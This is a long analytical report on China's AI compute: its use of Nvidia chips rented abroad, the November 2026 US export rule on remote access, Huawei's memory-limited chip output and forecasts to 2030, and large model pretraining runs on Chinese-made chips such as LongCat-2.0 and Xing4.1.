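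Several reports indicate that delays in communication with China do not prevent training in these data centers, as ChinaTalk had suggested. Besides the Alibaba and ByteDance cases, the Wall Street Journal uncovered one from March 2025, in which engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models on rented Nvidia servers and planned to take the models home, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware reports that the company had done the same before through a subsidiary in Singapore, and that working this way is more complicated than training in China. More recently, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) from the German AI news site KIberblick.

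Moving the training data abroad isn't a serious obstacle either. At about four bytes per token, the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4 would take up some 130 terabytes as plain text, which would fit on a set of drives in a suitcase.

None of the reports clearly separates pretraining from post-training. The hard drives suggest pretraining, because fine-tuning data takes up far less space. A cluster the size of Tencent's could technically do both, so the main constraint on pretraining abroad is legal access.

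The US treated owning chips abroad differently from renting them. Since November 2023 it has required a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a broader Biden-era rule on AI chips, and some exporters thought this meant they could supply Chinese companies outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance on May 31, 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied.

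NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the year in between as an opening the government had created, and reports that nobody knows how many chips went through it. The number may have been small at first, because McGuire, who wrote roughly seven months into that year, found no evidence of a large AI cluster abroad that a Chinese company both owned and operated. The guidance did not require existing data centers to shut down.

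### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the US extended its controls to rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau will review applications case by case.

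The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. A data center can provide Chinese companies with about 750 H100s, or 330 B200s, before the requirement applies.

That is far too little for frontier pretraining. The run that takes 77 days on 20,000 chips would take more than five years on 750 H100s. Splitting a large cluster into separately named sites wouldn't help, because the limit applies across data centers that are linked to share work, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A lab could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers and use them for small experiments, generating synthetic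 data and serving customers, but not for a large pretraining run, which can't be split into separate pieces.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. An owner that acquired them for other customers needs a license to offer them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies at this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about these older arrangements could be challenged. The threatened restrictions would hurt a cloud company that needs new chips every year more than one that is content with the chips it has.

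A separate provision requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Microsoft, for example, could equip its own data center in Johor without this license, but renting large amounts of that compute to Alibaba would fall under the remote-access rule.

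The requirement applies only when a supplier has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, and a Chinese company can still rent through a subsidiary registered elsewhere, as in the hard-drive case. Suppliers now have to investigate their customers' owners, which makes renting through a subsidiary harder but not impossible.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that selects videos or products for users, are also exempt. ByteDance runs huge recommender systems for TikTok and its other apps, so it has a legitimate reason to keep large clusters abroad. The same chips can train language models, and an outsider would have trouble telling how they were being used.

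The rule controls exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States. KIberblick likewise describes the rule as applying to data centers outside the United States. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill aimed at cloud rental, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl.

It's too early to measure the rule's effect, but Asian data centers have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to a headline in The Business Times. The newspaper also cites an index in which the hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7 percent from its level at the end of October. The drop could reflect fewer Chinese customers or new supply.

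People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. KIberblick calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027 in that case. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, could also slip further because of the rule. These are anonymous accounts of a worst case, which licenses, subsidiaries or smaller rentals could soften.

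Still, the forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot depends on chips abroad. If development time is inversely proportional to compute, a lab whose releases take twice as long has lost half its compute. Overseas chips are only 36 percent of ChinaTalk's national total, and losing that share would lengthen a six-month release cycle to a little over nine months. Either Moonshot relies on foreign data centers more than the average Chinese company does, or the chips it rents there are harder to replace than their H100e count implies. Both are plausible for a company that trains very large models and does not make its own chips.

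## How many AI chips China can make, now and by 2030

If the United States closed every channel for American chips, Chinese labs would depend on chips made in China. Huawei makes most of these, and in 2026 it will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's shortage of memory is currently a bigger obstacle than its weaker processors.

### From wafer to finished chip

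An AI chip starts as one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SMIC is the only Chinese manufacturer able to make them at the 7-nanometer level (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). A chip factory prints circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a silicon wafer. Export controls keep the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the finest patterns out of China, so SMIC has to expose a layer several times with older machines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects this twofold gap to last through 2030.

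Defects limit output further, because the share of working dies falls exponentially with die area. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would.

This probably explains why Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, does less arithmetic per second than the 910C before it. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, many of them made by TSMC, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect density in the example, 18 percent of the larger dies would work and 35 percent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield about 3.3 times as many working dies. A 950 is roughly two-thirds as fast as a 910C, so Huawei would still get about twice as much compute from each wafer.

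The chip then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make HBM, a manufacturer thins dies of DRAM (ordinary working memory), stacks eight or more of them and connects the layers with vertical wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron earned nearly all global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026). The US has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024.

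CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to fill the gap. At the end of October 2026, it planned to start producing HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report summarized in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Restrictions on importing equipment also make it harder for CXMT to expand (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*).

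In the last step, a packaging company mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense wiring. China has large, experienced packaging companies, but a failed package wastes good dies and scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages succeed, so a fifth of the memory would be lost at this stage.

Whichever part runs out first limits how many chips China can finish. In 2025 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million logic dies that year but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to McGuire. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025. Much of the uncertainty comes from stockpiles, since Huawei had obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC in violation of export rules, along with millions of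 foreign memory stacks.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates 2026 chip production by calculating how many chips each source of memory can support. The H100e column below converts those counts to H100 equivalents using the chips' published speeds, which are about half that of an H100 for the 950 and four-fifths for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
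| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 950PR doesn't use HBM. It probably uses something close to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in quantity. Its memory moves data less than half as fast as the 950DT's, so Huawei sells the 950PR mainly for processing users' prompts, a part of inference that depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

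Epoch AI estimates that Huawei has enough stockpiled HBM left for about 430,000 more 910C chips. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 GB each before the ban. If Huawei got 80 percent of them, it had 166 million GB. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million GB, leaving 45 million GB. At 128 GB per chip, with a fifth of the packages failing, that is enough for 280,000 chips. Memory smuggled in 2025 replaced some of the stockpiled memory that production would have used, leaving enough for another 150,000.

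The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled supply from unusual jumps in revenue at two memory distributors. It calls the estimate "highly speculative," but the estimate is too small to change the total much.

The estimate for Chinese HBM matters more, and it may be too high. As of November 25, 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Epoch AI itself allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip, so CXMT's HBM3E can't be in many Ascends before spring 2027. Any 950DTs built with Chinese memory in 2026 would need an earlier generation of HBM. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's total would be about 760,000 H100e.

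Nvidia will produce an estimated 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100e. That is 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and Nvidia's average chip is worth 3.9 H100e against Huawei's 0.59, or 6.6 times as much. Together, these differences give Nvidia about 26 times Huawei's total computing power, which Epoch AI rounds to 25. Even at the favorable end of the uncertainty ranges, Huawei would produce only 6 percent of Nvidia's total computing power.

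McGuire earlier forecast that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026 in a "very aggressive" scenario, and half as many in the median scenario. Epoch AI's estimate matches the aggressive scenario for 2025 and falls midway between the two scenarios for 2026. McGuire therefore seems to have underestimated Huawei's production, but the conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia still holds, because even in the aggressive scenario Huawei's compute would be only 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

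### The other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count and about 80 percent according to Epoch AI. The rest comes from rivals including Cambricon, Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Baidu and Alibaba, which designs chips through its subsidiary T-Head. If Huawei's share holds in 2026, Chinese designers together will make about 1.1 million H100e, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's output.

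J.P. Morgan and SemiAnalysis expected Huawei and Cambricon alone to supply more than a million Chinese-made accelerators in 2026, according to 3dtested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Chi and Xu reported two million accelerators for the first half of the year. If Huawei made half of its 1.5 million by June, other suppliers would account for well over a million of those. But the two million may include imports and small inference cards, so the figure can't be converted directly into compute.

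Huawei's Chinese rivals also compete with it for the same inputs. Fifteen Chinese chipmakers are seeking SMIC's limited 7-nanometer capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as Alibaba, Baidu and others expand. A new Chinese designer may therefore take production from Huawei without adding much to the country's total.

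### Why memory is the first limit

Liang and Li treat SMIC's capacity as the immediate constraint. James reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers the whole company, including many chips unrelated to AI.

SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck a year earlier, and recent prices support that conclusion. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E that sold in China for several hundred dollars in late 2025 cost about $4,000 a year later. The same report, summarized in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), found that Huawei had asked some customers to obtain their own memory. Huawei told customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which neither company may sell to China. These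 accounts are anonymous, and HBM is scarce worldwide, so the price increase doesn't only reflect a shortage in China. But Huawei would have little reason to ask customers to find memory if it had plenty and was short of processors instead.

The shortage has also made Chinese chips much more expensive. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for a 950DT card, up 20 to 50 percent from two months earlier, according to a Reuters report cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed the card cost $20,000, in which case Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At the quoted price, the B300 offers more than six times as much, if it still costs $40,000.

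Epoch AI splits the compute gap into two factors, how much memory each company can use and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte. It counts only the Ascend chips that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per GB | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73-fold | 2.7-fold | About 200-fold |
| 2028 | 11-fold | 9-fold | About 100-fold |

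Most of the gap in 2026 comes from memory. By 2028 CXMT should have many more production lines and fewer defects, but Nvidia's chips will have improved much faster than Huawei's, so each extra gigabyte of memory will add only a ninth as much compute for Huawei as for Nvidia. Huawei could put more arithmetic units on each chip to use its memory better, but this would require more silicon from SMIC, and processors could become the bottleneck.

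The combined gap in 2028 would be wider if Nvidia used less memory per chip than expected, because it could then build more chips from the same memory supply. Epoch AI assumed 256 GB for the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main chip in the 2028 model, but reported possibilities range from 192 GB to a terabyte.

### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM, or 1 percent of Nvidia's production. The estimate uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, adds a tenth as much. Huawei's output will be lower if processors or packaging run short before HBM does.

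The 1 percent forecast leaves out chips like the 950PR, which needs no HBM and provides over 40 percent of Huawei's compute in 2026. With the 950PR included, Huawei could make about 500,000 H100e that year using Chinese memory, or 2 percent of Nvidia's output. But Huawei's roadmap shows no plan to keep avoiding HBM in later generations. If Huawei follows that roadmap and smuggling stops, its total production in 2028 would be barely higher than in 2026, because the foreign stockpile will be gone.

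Smuggling HBM could raise output considerably, but not enough to match Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, its production would rise to 11 million H100e, about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at an assumed $15 per GB. The price would probably be far higher, since $4,000 for a stack of 24 or 36 GB is $110 to $170 per GB. At those prices the same memory would cost at least $300 billion, so this scenario is useful only as an upper limit.

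Epoch AI also made a rougher estimate for 2030. It optimistically assumes that China will start two million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That is close to the world's total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, but only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. Some published estimates put China's total at 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to between 8 and 13 million H100e a year.

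Nvidia's output will probably keep growing after 2028. In the model, it roughly doubles each year from 2026 to 2028. If that continued for two more years, Huawei's 12 to 18 million would be 3 to 4.5 percent of Nvidia's production in 2030.

China has received about 10 percent of the compute added worldwide since 2022, largely thanks to foreign chips. Its own chips would give it less than 5 percent of the compute added in 2026, because Nvidia's output alone is forecast to be more than 20 times as large, and Google and Amazon make chips too. Without imports, smuggling or chips rented abroad, China's share would therefore fall through 2028, even as its total compute grew. That share could recover somewhat by 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario and American growth slows.

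### The case for a faster catch-up

Huawei's own roadmap is more ambitious. It calls for the performance of Ascend chips to double with the 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028, and for memory bandwidth to rise from 4 to 14.4 TB per second. SMIC's next process is expected to fit only 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so nearly all of the fourfold gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If Huawei sells the 970 in volume on schedule, it will show that packaging can make up for much of SMIC's disadvantage. Even then, the chip would only come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024.

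Progress in memory could come sooner. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. If CXMT raised its yield from 25 to 70 percent, it would get almost three times as much usable memory from the same wafers. Epoch AI's forecast already includes better yields, so it would change only if CXMT improved faster than expected or built more factories than SemiAnalysis forecasts.

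Huawei is also developing its own memory, and will present a custom HBM design at ISSCC, a major chip conference, in February 2027. The design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the latest standard, HBM4, and bonds five layers directly, copper to copper, without the usual solder bumps. 王 cautions that the design's connection to the Ascend chips is unclear. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) presents this work and CXMT's as growing competition for Samsung and SK Hynix. Even if the design works, output will depend on making millions of stacks with few defects, which a conference paper can't demonstrate.

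Another argument is that Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) calls this strategy "different game, different rules." *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online forum discussion, gives the good precedent of Google training Gemini 2.5 on chips that were each half as fast as an H100.

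However, larger systems make better use of chips but don't increase the supply, and according to the same discussion, China's lack of chips remains decisive. One SuperPoD of Ascend 950s equals about 4,100 H100e, and all the 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would fill only about 130 SuperPoDs. Huawei hasn't published how much data can cross the whole system at once. A high figure would support its claim to compete at the system level.

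Even free electricity would do little to offset Huawei's higher cost per unit of arithmetic, because electricity is a small part of the cost of a new chip. A chip that draws one kilowatt continuously for five years uses about $3,500 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than a tenth of the price of a 950DT. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that less efficient chips can still be worth running where power is cheap enough, at least for inference. This is true of chips that already exist. The argument would be stronger for new chips if Chinese chips became plentiful and cheap while American data centers ran short of power.

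After 2030 the forecasts are much less certain. Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area without printing smaller features. Its first phone chip made this way, in 2026, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter than its predecessor. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031. Much of the equipment for bonding the layers is outside US export controls, and Chinese companies already use the technique in storage chips, so China can pursue this route more easily than advanced lithography.

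AI chips are harder to fold into two layers than phone chips because they are larger and run hotter. When a factory bonds whole wafers together, it can't discard bad dies before bonding. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of two-layer chips the size of a large AI die would. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

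According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China estimates that it will take ten years to catch up in chip production. Industry observers quoted in Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) expect substantially greater breakthroughs within three years. SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was a record, but 91 percent of it came from China, where many customers have few alternatives, so it is weak evidence of how SMIC compares with TSMC. A better early sign would be a large folded AI chip in mass production before 2030. Huawei may be moving in that direction. Its 2026 chip folds only the most critical parts, but a paper listed in IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) describes folding across a full phone chip.

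## Pretraining large models on Chinese-made chips

Chinese companies have pretrained large models on Chinese-made chips, but with far less compute than the biggest American runs. The largest known example is LongCat-2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. Pretraining it took about 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Chinese chips also do less useful work in pretraining than their peak speed suggests, so China's compute shortage is worse for pretraining than H100e counts imply.

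### Why pretraining is harder than inference

In pretraining, the whole cluster works on one model and the chips exchange results at every step, so one slow machine can delay thousands of others. A company that serves a model to users runs many separate copies of it, so if one crashes, the others keep working. Much of reinforcement learning is similar to serving, because most of the time goes to generating attempts at tasks.

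Failures therefore waste a larger share of a cluster's time as it grows. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had an interruption about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 50,000 would have one about every hour, and if each took 15 minutes to fix, the cluster would lose a quarter of its time. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) assumes that a large cluster of Chinese chips makes progress only 40 to 75 percent of the time. Meta's cluster made progress more than 90 percent of the time.

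Software is another handicap. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which comes with well-tested kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip). 云鹏 writes in *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026) that a team leaving CUDA has to rework its kernels, the communication between chips and sometimes the model's architecture, and also keep a cluster of 10,000 chips stable. Huawei's Ascend chips are strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at vector operations, such as rescaling a list of numbers, so a model designed for Nvidia chips can leave much of an Ascend idle. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes retraining DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascends, which involved building an AI agent just to optimize difficult kernels.

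The Ascend 910C also doesn't support FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format DeepSeek uses to train its models. It does support 8-bit integers, and DeepSeek has converted its models to that format for inference, but training with integers is much harder. The corrections to the parameters vary enormously in size, and integers are evenly spaced, so many of the small corrections would round to zero. A lab with 910Cs will normally train in 16-bit numbers instead, at about half the speed. Huawei's newer 950 series does support FP8.

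### What 16,000 Ascends are worth

According to a transcript that circulated online, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Bloomberg reported on July 25 that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. That suggests a real discussion leaked, but it doesn't confirm the transcript's wording or the chip figures.

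Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio with an engineering model and found that it varies with the type of work. The last column below applies their ratios to DeepSeek's reported 16,000 chips.

| Measure | Ascends per Nvidia chip | Nvidia equivalent of 16,000 Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 | 8,000 |
| Raw arithmetic and inference | 3 to 5 | 3,200 to 5,300 |
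| Training | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

Liang's ratio holds up well for inference. In a public test, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 4,000 GB300s would process 4.4 trillion a day. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascends running the larger V4 model would process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion. The Nvidia test used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia chips, so the true ratio may be somewhat better for Huawei.

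The training ratio is about twice as high. An Ascend 950DT has about a fifth of a GB300's raw arithmetic speed. The remaining factor of 1.6 to 2 comes from lower utilization and more time lost to failures. This factor is uncertain because it rests on assumptions about how well Ascend clusters run rather than a test of the same training job on both chips. If Huawei's customers learned to run their clusters as well as Nvidia's do, the ratio would fall to about five to one.

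If the transcript is accurate, then, DeepSeek's Ascends are a substantial fleet for serving users but a small one for pretraining.

### LongCat-2.0

Meituan has published the main figures needed to calculate LongCat-2.0's training compute. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model card, gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND rule,

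C = 6 × (4.8 × 10^10) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about three times the compute Meituan used to train its previous large model, LongCat-Flash. That model has 27 billion active parameters on average, and the LongCat team trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025).

How long LongCat-2.0 took depends on the chips, which Meituan hasn't named. Its launch post mentions "over 50K AI ASICs" (chips designed for AI) with much less memory than the 80 GB of an Nvidia H800, according to Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that they were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar. A 910B can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 30 percent utilization, the figure Huawei reported for training its own Pangu Ultra model on about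 6,000 Ascends. If the cluster also made progress 60 percent of the time, the run would have taken

days = (1.0 × 10^25) / (50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 86,400) ≈ 32

which is close to their own estimate of 33 days. With running time at 75 or 40 percent, it would have taken 26 or 49 days.

Other evidence also suggests that pretraining took about a month. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's post, reports that it took "more than a month," although Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found no disclosed duration. Nugraha quotes the model card as giving "millions of accelerator-days" of pretraining, whereas a version from before the weights were released gives "accelerator-hours." The figure in days must be closer to the truth, since even nine million accelerator-hours would occupy the whole cluster for only about a week.

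Meituan may instead have used about 25,000 910Cs and counted the two processors in each chip separately. Each processor has 64 GB of the chip's 128 GB of memory, and software can treat the two as separate devices. Meituan also grouped its machines into superpods of up to 48. With eight 910Cs per machine, a full superpod would hold 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. The calculation above would barely change, because each processor is about as fast as a 910B. If Meituan used 50,000 complete 910Cs and still needed more than a month, less than 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity went to useful work.

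Huawei probably made the chips, though this too is an inference. Tabbit mentions that Meituan acknowledged Huawei's communication library. The launch post that Nugraha examined never calls the chips Chinese, but The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes the company describing a "50,000-chip domestic compute cluster." Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) lists Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX as companies whose hardware supports the finished model, but that doesn't show whose hardware trained it. Outsiders can download and test the model, but they can't tell from its parameters which chips trained it.

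Meituan had to design the model and the training system around the chips' limits. The parameters alone take up 3.55 TB at 16-bit precision, which would fill the memory of 56 chips with 64 GB each. Training also requires storing the gradients, the optimizer's running averages and intermediate results. Meituan divided the work in six ways, for instance by placing different experts, layers and parts of a text on different chips. The model also has 135 billion parameters in a table of common token sequences. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, so the table adds capacity without making each training step much slower.

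According to the model card, the run had no rollbacks to an earlier saved copy of the model and no unrecoverable loss spikes. One safeguard was to use calculations that always give exactly the same result from the same inputs, so engineers can repeat a suspicious calculation and treat any difference as a sign of faulty hardware.

Meituan's optimizations raised training throughput by more than 35 percent over what it called a "naive implementation," but that figure doesn't compare the cluster with an Nvidia one. Tabbit also mentions a 70 percent reduction in failures, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute to Huawei. The starting rate is unknown, so the remaining failures could still have been frequent.

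LongCat-2.0 is a capable model, but well behind the best ones available when it came out. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on real software problems, it scored 59.5 percent, slightly above GPT-5.5's 58.6 and well below Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2. Third-party tests put it near smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. The same training calculations would produce essentially the same model on Nvidia hardware, only faster. Using Chinese chips affects the model's quality indirectly, by limiting how large a training run Meituan can do and how many experiments it can run first.

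### Xing4.1 and the other domestic runs

China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is smaller than LongCat-2.0, but the hardware used to train it is much clearer. The state-owned phone company pretrained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to the usual American training software. The model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. A 32-page technical report covers the architecture, cluster-scale training and post-training, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The team capped the model at 300 billion total and 20 billion active parameters so that it would respond quickly when an AI agent called it many times in a row.

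Assuming China Telecom used 30 trillion tokens, pretraining would take 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of LongCat-2.0's compute. The cluster's 8,192 910Cs could finish in about a month if they ran 60 percent of the time at 30 percent utilization. Their combined speed is about a third that of 50,000 910Bs.

Chi and Xu report that engineers from China Telecom and Huawei adjusted the model's architecture to rely less on the Ascend's weak vector units, which helped raise training throughput by 15 to 30 percent. In an announcement carried in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), Huawei also credits the fast links in its SuperPoD system. China Telecom livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards for three days in November. The livestream was partly publicity, but it gives outsiders some evidence of the hardware used, and they have no such evidence for LongCat-2.0.

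In SuperCLUE, a Chinese set of benchmarks, Xing4.1 came third in coding and scored 96.2 on agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leaders. Those leaders included "Flash" models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are smaller, cheaper versions of those companies' models. Xing4.1 is therefore competitive with other models of its class, which is easier than matching frontier American models.

Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has also pretrained its Seed-OSS series of open models on Chinese chips. These runs make it hard to dismiss LongCat-2.0 as a single dubious claim. But as recently as June 17, 2026, none of China's top models was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026).

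### Which parts of DeepSeek V4 used Huawei chips

There is little evidence that DeepSeek V4 is an exception, though it is sometimes cited as one. When DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026, it described the model as optimized for Ascend, and Huawei announced that its 950 systems would support it. Both statements are about running the finished model. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training, but TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* describes Chinese chips as being used only for inference.

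The two reports could both be partly right if DeepSeek used Ascends to generate synthetic data or attempts at reinforcement learning tasks. This work counts as part of training, but the chips run inference to do it. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascends could handle DeepSeek's current user traffic and much of its post-training.

Those chips could in principle also have pretrained V4. It needed about as much pretraining compute as LongCat-2.0, which 16,000 910Cs could supply in about 50 days under the same assumptions as before. This is less likely, though, because DeepSeek trains in FP8 and would have had to change its method to suit the 910C's number formats. The FP8-capable 950DT wasn't due until late 2026, months after V4's release. V4 was more likely pretrained on Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed which chips it used.

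*SLAI T-Rex* shows that other teams have used Ascends to train V4 further, not only to run it. They updated all of the model's parameters on a CloudMatrix 384 system, first through continued pretraining on specialized text and then through fine-tuning. This requires the same synchronization as ordinary pretraining but uses far fewer tokens than the 33 trillion in V4's original pretraining.

### The largest sites

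Huawei has at least one site that could support a much larger run than LongCat-2.0's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, uses 170 megawatts for computing and cost $6.4 billion. The site has grown from 19,000 H100e in June 2025, but it is still only about 7 percent of the size of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest AI data center.

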